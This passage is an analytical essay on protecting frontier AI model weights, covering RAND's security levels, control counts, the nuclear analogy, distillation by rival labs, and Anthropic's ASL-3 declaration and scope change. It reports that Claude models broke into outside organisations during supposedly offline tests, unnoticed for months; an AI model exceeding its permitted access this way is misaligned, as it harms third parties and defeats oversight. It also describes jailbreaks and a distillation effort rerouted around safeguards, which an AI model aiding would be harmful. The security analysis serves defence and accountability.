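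If the chance of finding and disclosing a theft is 95 percent, only ten victims report no theft, and the share falls to 10 in 810, or about 1 percent. The 30 percent figure combines detection and disclosure, which a developer can improve separately. A company that finds 60 percent of thefts and discloses half of those discloses 30 percent overall, and a binding promise to disclose would double that figure without new security equipment.

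Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed weight theft up to December 2025, but they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. On 5 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments that found OpenAI and Anthropic still vulnerable to skilled state hackers. Two summaries of that report, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), do not mention a theft. A reader who believes the assessments might still start with a higher estimate of the probability that weights have been stolen. If that estimate is 50 percent, and a theft has the same 30 percent chance of being discovered and disclosed, the lack of any reported theft lowers it only to 41 percent.

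A serious incident can go unnoticed for months, even at a company with plenty of security staff. According to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. The first breaches happened in April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told the reporters that Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them". Nobody stole weights, and a misconfigured test is different from a spy trying to hide. But for about three months Anthropic could have said, truthfully, that it knew of no such breach.

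A developer could make an absence of reported thefts more informative by measuring how well it detects them. It might place a dummy file the size of the weights on its servers, ask a test team to copy it out twenty times by different means, and report how often the security staff noticed. Noticing nineteen of the twenty would support a detection rate of around 95 percent, though only against attackers like the test team.

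### Where the defender of weights is better off

Plutonium made in the 1960s will still work in a bomb today, but weights lose much of their value as newer models overtake them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) noted that many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the usefulness of an AI model depends on how well it performs. If so, a developer needs to keep a given set of weights secret for only a few years. Some dangers last longer, however, because a model that can find flaws in software keeps that ability after a better one comes out.

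Running the weights also takes hardware. Just loading two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. An amateur would struggle to get that many chips, but a state would not. Serving millions of customers takes far more, and Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips. The shortage of chips makes theft for resale unattractive, but it is less of an obstacle to an intelligence service that wants the model for its own hackers.

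Chip shortages can make theft more tempting, because a thief with finished weights can skip training. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that training a leading model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

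Researchers disagree about how much AI policy can borrow from nuclear policy. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They note that states with little else in common cooperated to keep fissile material away from terrorists, and argue that states could find similar common ground on AI. Their plan combines control of AI chips, protection of weights and research, and safeguards built into the models.

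The comparison with nuclear material rests largely on chips, which are physical objects. Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that inspectors could support AI treaties by counting advanced chips, much as they account for uranium. Scher and Thiergart describe how this might work. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed, and operators would keep registers of what the chips had been used for. The count would show if a chip was missing, but not if a file of weights had been copied.

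*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) accepts the parallel between enriching uranium and training a model, but with one key difference. Someone who learns the science of nuclear weapons still has to obtain the material, while someone who obtains published weights can skip the enormous computing effort of training and needs only moderate expertise to use them. The paper concludes that developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments should act before such weights are widely available.

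Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear framework altogether. They compare the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think chips, unlike plutonium and enriched uranium, do not meet that condition, because smugglers already move chips, rivals will learn to make them and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Klyman and Piliero are less dismissive of chip controls, but they consider it nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading once it exists. They would put more effort into agreements about how countries use AI.

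Chip controls seem to slow Chinese developers down without stopping them, based on the evidence in Transformer's article. Liang's complaint suggests that a shortage of chips is holding them back. But Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand.

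*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Material accounting is one such policy. Critics are right that it fails for weights, and understanding why helps readers see which progress figures to distrust.

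### What carries over from nuclear security

The NRC treats accounting as one part of a system that also includes physical protection and information security, and those other parts apply even if a thief leaves the original in place. Keeping material in fewer places is the clearest example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that developers can centralise weights on secured servers, and every copy they delete is one fewer to defend. But deleting a copy achieves less than emptying a Russian storehouse of nuclear material, because it doesn't prove that nobody copied the file beforehand.

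A developer could also name the attackers it defends against, as the Harvard definition of nuclear security did, so that its testers know whom to imitate. One such attacker might be a single engineer with access to the weights who is working with a foreign intelligence service. Performance tests matter even more for weights than for uranium, because officials could count the uranium after the break-in at Y-12, but a developer could not check for stolen weights that way.

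Developers can require two people to approve access to weights, like the two-person rule for nuclear material, and can vet their staff as nuclear sites do. Security systems for weights also need maintenance, probably more often than those at nuclear sites. The Russian facility whose equipment broke down had gone about four years without American visits, while a software update can introduce a vulnerability into a developer's systems overnight.

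### Capabilities that leave by other routes

A developer could protect every copy of its weights and still lose much of what makes the model valuable. One way this can happen is through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But a rival can also do it without permission or access to the weights, by asking a model millions of questions and training on the answers.

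Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes unauthorised campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and says that Alibaba used such material to train its Qwen models. Anthropic's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to a model trained this way. The figures come from Anthropic, which is accusing its competitors, and they measure the number of exchanges, not the ability gained from them. Transformer notes that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' skill.

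Weak points matter here, as they do with copies of weights. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model that it judged less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which were not open to the general public. Restricting access seems to help, but a company that sells a model's answers has to give its customers some access.

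Rivals can also catch up by learning a developer's research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a year's worth of these improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. The researchers found 44 ways such knowledge could get out, and the experts they consulted rated those involving people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees give some of it away by accident in conference talks and casual conversation, which limits on network traffic cannot prevent.

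## RAND's security levels and its 2026 list of controls

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of protection to match each one. A developer can use this scale to name the attackers it defends against, and journalists and security specialists now use labels such as "SL3", for Security Level 3, as shorthand. The label can mean either that a system would probably stop a certain class of attacker or that it has the measures on a certain list. The two meanings differ because a company could have every measure on the list and still fail to stop the attacker.

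### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues define each class, which they call an operational capacity (OC), mainly by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
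| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | State agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The OC3 figures describe a crime syndicate. An insider has much less money and skill but starts with access to the company's systems. Nevo and colleagues put the two in the same class because a company has to invest about the same amount to stop either one, although the measures that stop them overlap only partly.

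The classes are unevenly spaced. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. An OC5 operation therefore has a thousand times the money of an OC3 operation, and it has a hundred times the people. Because of this gap, it would be wrong to describe a developer that can stop OC3, the third of the five classes, as 60 percent of the way to stopping OC5.

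### Estimated chances of success

RAND (2024) estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 routes to the weights. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts rated attacks from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), commented on drafts and discussed the results in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average.

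The row for bribing or recruiting an employee looks like this:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of success | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |

RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so these figures are not the chance of a theft. RAND also assumes that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 defences, plus any specific defence the attack is aimed at. The table therefore shows how dangerous bribery is to a company that has done little about it, but not how likely bribery is to succeed against a company at SL3.

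RAND used the scores to help assign each defensive measure to a security level. A measure against an attack goes in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, and RAND introduces a programme against insider threats at SL3. The researchers then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add layers of protection that would hold if others failed.

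### The five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Aim | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to stop amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely to stop most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely to stop crime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
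| SL4 | Likely to stop most standard state operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The aim for SL5 is weaker than those for the other levels. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, where opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise among these views.

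RAND cautioned that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American compliance regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified four elements: an organisation with the authority and expertise to run the regime, security requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and penalties. RAND's levels offer only a draft of the requirements, so a company can announce that it has reached SL3 without anyone having checked.

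### The 262 controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls for meeting the third level, which protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to twelve months.

The researchers adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 RAND had organised its measures under its own headings instead, because it thought AI-specific categories would be clearer. Using the NIST catalogue should make the list easier to adopt, since many organisations with high security needs already work from it and can see what they would have to add. NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI, including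 the protection of model weights, in a project called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems).

In its summary of the 2026 report, RAND links the controls to the 31 attacks but does not explain how it arrived at that number. In the 2024 table, 29 of the 38 attacks score above 1 for OC3, and 13 score 4 or 5. Neither count matches 31, so RAND has probably revised its list of attacks, its scores or its threshold.

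The number of controls also depends on how finely RAND divides them. Its 2024 overview tables list roughly a hundred measures for the first three levels together, but some of these were very broad. One was to implement the measures in NIST's Special Publication 800-171 "or equivalent", which is a whole standard. The increase to 262 therefore does not mean that SL3 has become more than twice as demanding. A company that was 90 percent complete on the old list could be well above or below 90 percent on the new one, just as the Russian upgrade programme's progress looked different depending on whether officials counted buildings or tonnes.

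Suppose a company has 240 of the 262 controls in place, or 92 percent. RAND's summary sets no pass mark and does not rank the controls by importance, so it can't settle whether this company is at SL3. The 2024 study describes the measures for each level as estimated minimum requirements, which suggests that 240 is not enough. But it also accepts that a company might achieve the same goals in slightly different ways, and it recommends using the benchmark to see whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect, so 240 could be enough.

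Without a rule, people use the label loosely, and a company with 240 controls could be described as either roughly at SL3 or not fully there. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the security of leading AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, while a former White House official quoted by Free Press Journal said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully" there.

One possible rule would judge each attack separately. A company would count as protected against bribery only if it had every control that addresses bribery, and it would reach SL3 only if it were protected against all 31 attacks. Readers would then learn much more about the 22 missing controls, such as whether they all concern bribery, which would mean one serious gap, or leave gaps in protection against most of the 31 attacks.

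### What exists for SL4 and SL5

The main public description of SL4 still seems to be RAND's 2024 benchmark. It calls for confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, and for a security team that can discover unknown software flaws on its own. It also calls for the company to try to steal its own weights, by both automated and manual means. A company that followed this benchmark would therefore have some test results to report as well as a count of controls.

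In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. It estimated that the necessary measures could take about five years to develop and put in place, and expected companies to need help from the national security community.

Two years later RAND was more optimistic about one use of AI, running a model that has already been trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that a company or government could construct today with proven technology. They would use data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. Because the buildings would have few outside connections, fixed software and very limited physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This does not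 overturn the 2024 judgment, which concerned models that interact with the internet. RAND is still asking others to begin detailed design and prototypes.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers training and research. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about a hundred members from AI companies, government security and data-centre firms. The acknowledgements include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, among others, with a note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse all of the draft.

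The proposed system is a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights would sit in more tightly protected "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only approved and digitally signed code could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it impractical to send the weights over the network, so staff would have to move large files on encrypted disks. Only people who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter the protected zones without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs.

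Three features of this work affect what a company could claim on the basis of it:

- The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. "We could reach SL5 in six months" is a claim about readiness. Someone who steals the weights before the company activates SL5 faces weaker defences.
- The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting systems. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 requires many other controls, so a company could meet every requirement in the draft and still fall short.
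- The physical requirements draw on US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, but the draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the building. An approval of this kind is weaker evidence than one from an outsider.

Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from state attackers. If encryption can't, companies may be unable to train one model across distant data centres.

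Thiergart asked in a May 2025 talk (*Security*) whether a company could still run its models for users under SL5. RAND's data-centre design suggests that it could for a few specialised uses, but that would not be enough for a company that earns its money by serving the public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo adds that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a commercial disadvantage if its main competitors do not do the same.

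### What a count of controls hides

Suppose a thief has five possible routes to the weights, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The developer installs controls that cut the chance to 2 percent on each of four routes. A thief who knows which route is easiest still has a 50 percent chance, even though the developer reports that the work is 80 percent done.

A thief who tries all five routes fails only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the thief's chance of success was 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent, before the developer protected any routes. With four routes protected, it is 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.5), or about 54 percent.

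| Routes protected | Reported progress | Thief uses the easiest route | Thief tries all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 97% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 54% |
| 5 | 100% | 2% | 10% |

Reported progress rises by the same amount each time the company protects another route, but the risk falls unevenly. If a thief tries every route, protecting the first lowers the risk by 3 percentage points and protecting the last lowers it by 44. If the thief picks the easiest route, protecting the first four does not lower the risk. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the security staff, so 54 percent is probably too high for a company that monitors its systems well.

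A count can also understate progress. If the developer left all five routes at 50 percent but limited the flow of data out of its servers, a thief who reached the weights might get them out only one time in ten. The chance of success by any single route would then fall to 5 percent. For a thief who tried all five, it would fall to between 10 and 23 percent, depending on whether a thief stopped by the limit once could try to get past it again. This one control would achieve more than the controls on four separate routes did, but would add only one to the count.

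Thiergart and colleagues include such a limit in their draft because it should prevent theft even when other measures fail. But the experts RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. In general, the experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which mattered most, so it is hard to fix a count of controls by giving the important ones more weight.

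### How a company can lose a level

A company could keep all 262 controls working and still fall below SL3, because RAND defines the level by the attackers a system can stop and defines those attackers by their resources. Ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million count as OC3 attackers whatever tools they use. If AI lets them do what used to take a hundred people, SL3 becomes harder to meet.

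Nevo and colleagues expected some of this. They marked seven of the 38 attacks as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI systems.

In the same May 2025 talk, Thiergart reported that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A year earlier, RAND's experts had given amateurs at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw of this kind. This one discovery does not show that amateurs can now find and exploit such flaws reliably. But according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, leading models may now rival some of the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers.

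Improvements like these would also change the lists. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, scored 1 for crime syndicates (OC3) and 2 for OC4, and RAND's benchmark introduces protection against them at SL4. If AI raised the OC3 score to 2, RAND's rule would move some of that protection down to SL3. A company that had met the old SL3 list would then fail the new one, even with all its existing controls still in place.

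Defenders can use AI too, and a company that finds and fixes its own flaws faster may keep its security level or even raise it. To establish this, the company needs new tests against attackers with current tools, because checking that its controls are still installed is not enough.

### The case for one scale, and against one number

RAND's main argument for fixed levels is that organisations that define their own requirements can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security takes. A shared scale also makes claims more specific. Informed readers can tell that a company reporting SL3 does not claim to stop states, which they could not tell from "our weights are secure". Nevo used the levels to argue that leading companies' public commitments did not amount to a plan for robust security, which would have been harder if each company had used its own terms.

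The most serious objection is that a single number hides differences a reader would care about. RAND defines its levels for a system, but people routinely apply them to whole companies, which keep weights in several places. The level also covers only the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a separate scale for research methods, and a company might aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods. SL3 requires protection against both crime syndicates and a company's own staff, and a company could do well on the first and poorly on the second. Strictly, that company is not at SL3, but calling it "nearly SL3" would hide the weakness.

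RAND also acknowledged that a very prescriptive framework can draw an organisation's attention away from its particular needs and towards a predefined list. A security team with 22 controls left to install might start with the easiest, because each adds one to the total, even when a control outside the list would do more good.

These are strong objections to reporting only a number, but much weaker objections to using the scale. A company could report that its training servers have had all 262 controls since May, that its research servers lack nine, all against insiders, and that an outside team has tested only the training servers. That report relies on RAND's list and gives readers what they need to judge the claim. Newspapers might still shorten it to "SL3". But without a common scale, companies could more easily go back to saying that their weights are secure, and outsiders would have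 less to check that claim against.

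## Anthropic's 2025 declaration that it met its ASL-3 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Eight days before the release, it had shortened the list of attackers those protections had to stop. Both steps are public, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic met the standard, largely because they disagree about what it covered.

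### What the standard asked for

ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A model required ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

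The 2023 policy listed specific controls. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced that list in October 2024 with a required outcome and clarified which attackers counted. To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, its measures had to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic put no number on "highly" or "most", so the phrase gets much of its meaning from two lists of attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that announced the new protections, reprints both:

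- In scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- Out of scope are state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about.

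### The change to the footnote

Anthropic rewrote the footnote on the words "internal employees" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. The only insiders the old footnote explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

Anthropic defines these terms by access. A basic insider does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. A brilliant hacker in the sales department is therefore a basic insider, and a new engineer who can ask for an hour on the right server is a sophisticated one. (Read literally, an engineer who could ask but hasn't yet done so fits both definitions. Anthropic presumably means the second to apply.)

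| Employee who might steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Has or can request access, and acts alone | Not excluded | Out of scope |
| Works for a state, but is not highly sophisticated | Not excluded | Out of scope |
| Works for a state and is highly sophisticated | Out of scope | Out of scope |

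The main text still lists "internal employees" as in scope, although the employees best placed to steal the weights no longer are. Anthropic has not published how many employees this excludes. The change also widened the gap between ASL-3 and RAND's SL3, which readers can easily confuse because of their similar names. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, with no exception for those with access.

### What Anthropic declared

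Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model needed the standard, but it could not rule this out, and the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons.

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software, and changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it considered more experimental than the rest.

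Anthropic mostly reports coverage. It mentions red-team exercises, penetration tests and outside audits, and says that audits of its early designs produced important suggestions, but it doesn't disclose how long any team tried, what access the testers had or whether they reached the weights. It describes its limit on outgoing data as preliminary and expects to tighten it "over time" until a thief would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed. Its list of further work includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls had exceptions on the day of the announcement.

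Only one reported figure can be compared with a target. The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would need to be dedicated to security, and Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent were in "security and security-adjacent roles". If more than about one in 26 of the people in those roles were in security-adjacent ones, the share dedicated to security was below 5 percent.

Anthropic was also less explicit about theft than about misuse. It said it believed its measures made it robust to persistent misuse attempts, as the misuse standard requires. For theft, it set out the standard and matched its measures to the criteria in a table, but it never wrote that it was now "highly protected", though activating the standard implies that it thought so. It added that it was not claiming "total assurance", which nobody could reasonably expect.

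### Anthropic's reasons for leaving some insiders out

A company can have good reasons to narrow a security goal, since every control costs money and slows research, and the people who work with the weights every day are the hardest to guard against without stopping their work. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses do not warrant protection against those people. The weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. With models that can do AI research, the company worried mainly that they might sabotage its work from inside, which they could do without being stolen.

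The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about the small number of employees is weaker. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the harm, which depends on how many people end up with the model. One employee could give everybody the weights by posting them online. Anthropic's argument about research models also leaves out what a less careful rival might do with a stolen one.

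A commenter under a LessWrong post (the subject of the dispute below) quoted the objection that criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. Under the new footnote, Anthropic must still defend against such attacks, because criminal groups remain in scope. But defending against a stolen account is very similar to defending against its owner. If Anthropic's controls would fail against a dishonest engineer, they might well fail against a gang that has taken over an honest engineer's laptop. Anthropic had installed one control that helps in both cases, requiring a second person's approval, so it had some defence even against the insiders its standard excludes.

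The standard is less clear about bribery, which RAND's experts thought likely to work for crime syndicates against a poorly defended company. If a gang bribes an engineer who has access, the gang is in scope but the engineer is not, and the standard does not specify which of the two determines whether the attack is in scope.

### Eight days

Even if the narrower scope was right, the timing of the change made the announcement harder to interpret. A company that could stop everyone on the list except its own privileged engineers would have failed the standard on 13 May and passed it on 22 May without adding any security measures.

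There is no public evidence that Anthropic was in this position. It may have met the older wording too, or it may have noticed only while preparing to apply the standard that the wording was stricter than the threat required. Companies often find such problems when a rule is about to apply to them. But Anthropic also wanted to release a model for which it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and a less demanding standard made that easier. Anthropic has not published an assessment against the old wording dated before 14 May, which would settle the matter.

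Anthropic disclosed the change. Its public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes the old versions and a marked-up copy of the new text, and the changelog gives the reasons. The activation report lists sophisticated insiders among the attackers out of scope. This disclosure is much better than the US Energy Department's performance report for fiscal 2010, in which the department lowered a target without explaining why.

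The disclosure had two faults. Anthropic's updates page called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote", which fairly describes the edit but not its effect on the scope. The activation report does not mention that the scope had just changed, so someone who read only that report would know who was excluded but not that some of them had been included the week before. One more sentence would have fixed this: "We meet the standard as revised on 14 May, and we did (or did not) meet the previous version."

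In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* complains more broadly that the company released a model it classified as risky without satisfying requirements it had earlier promised to meet.

### The dispute over data-centre staff

In November 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk write, argued that the companies that run Anthropic's models could steal the weights. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The standard covers corporate espionage teams and does not exempt those companies. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a team to take the weights,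 the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty. If so, Anthropic was not highly protected against one of the attackers its standard covers.

Habryka cared about whether Anthropic's policy meant anything. He did not think the company was being especially reckless, and he had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious.

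Two Anthropic employees replied with different defences. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company had extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments without exceptions, and that he would agree it was in violation if it had made any. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because of the May update. Habryka said Clinton then also cited that update in a short email.

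The second defence works only if staff at a data-centre company count as Anthropic's insiders. Habryka thought this an extreme stretch, while Karnofsky found it natural and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka's argument is stronger, because the footnote depends on the words "internal employees" and the standard has a separate criterion for partners, who must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's, including protection against insider threats. Habryka also reported that Claude and Gemini agreed with him, but this is weak evidence.

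Pressed further, Karnofsky said he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". The difference matters for a technician who can open a server cabinet, and so has access to the system, but isn't authorised to see the weights. If access to the system is enough, and partners' staff count as insiders, the technician is outside the standard's scope and Habryka's objection fails. If the footnote requires authorisation, Anthropic has to be highly protected against the technician.

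Karnofsky accepted that consequence. He wrote that he did not know all the details and that the judgment was not his to make, but his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access. Habryka thought this unlikely, so their dispute, which had been about wording, was now about facts.

Outsiders can't see those facts. Another commenter, whose name is not shown, pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon staff no way to read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's paper on the subject describes safeguards that most data centres lack. The Nitro review is real evidence about Amazon, but it doesn't cover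 the other two hosts, and Habryka is right if any one of the three is weak.

A performance test at each host would be the best evidence. Anthropic could give a capable team several weeks with a working rack of servers, help from local managers and permission to alter the access logs, and then publish whether the team got the weights. It could also look up and publish how many people, at Anthropic and at its partners, have access or can request it. Habryka and Karnofsky were both guessing at this number. Habryka had expected 50 to 100 people but took Karnofsky's first reading to cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

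They also disagreed about whether anyone would try. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year, while Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams dedicated to stealing from partners. The likelihood of an attempt affects how much anyone should worry, but not whether Anthropic met the standard, which lists attackers by type regardless of how likely they are to try.

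Anthropic had a better textual argument that neither employee seems to have used. The standard excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws, and Google could plausibly be one of them. Habryka objected that this theft would need no such attack, but the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, whether or not a particular theft requires them. He also objected, fairly, that a list including Google and Amazon would be hard to keep to ten. Only Anthropic knows who is on the list.

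### What happened to ASL-3 in 2026

During the argument, Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the passage, and that such specific detail was probably a bad idea in general. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter alone.

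Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the rewrite, said that implementing the old ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible" and that the company had been improving the protections since. That statement does not address whether the standard would have been feasible with the insider wording that Anthropic removed.

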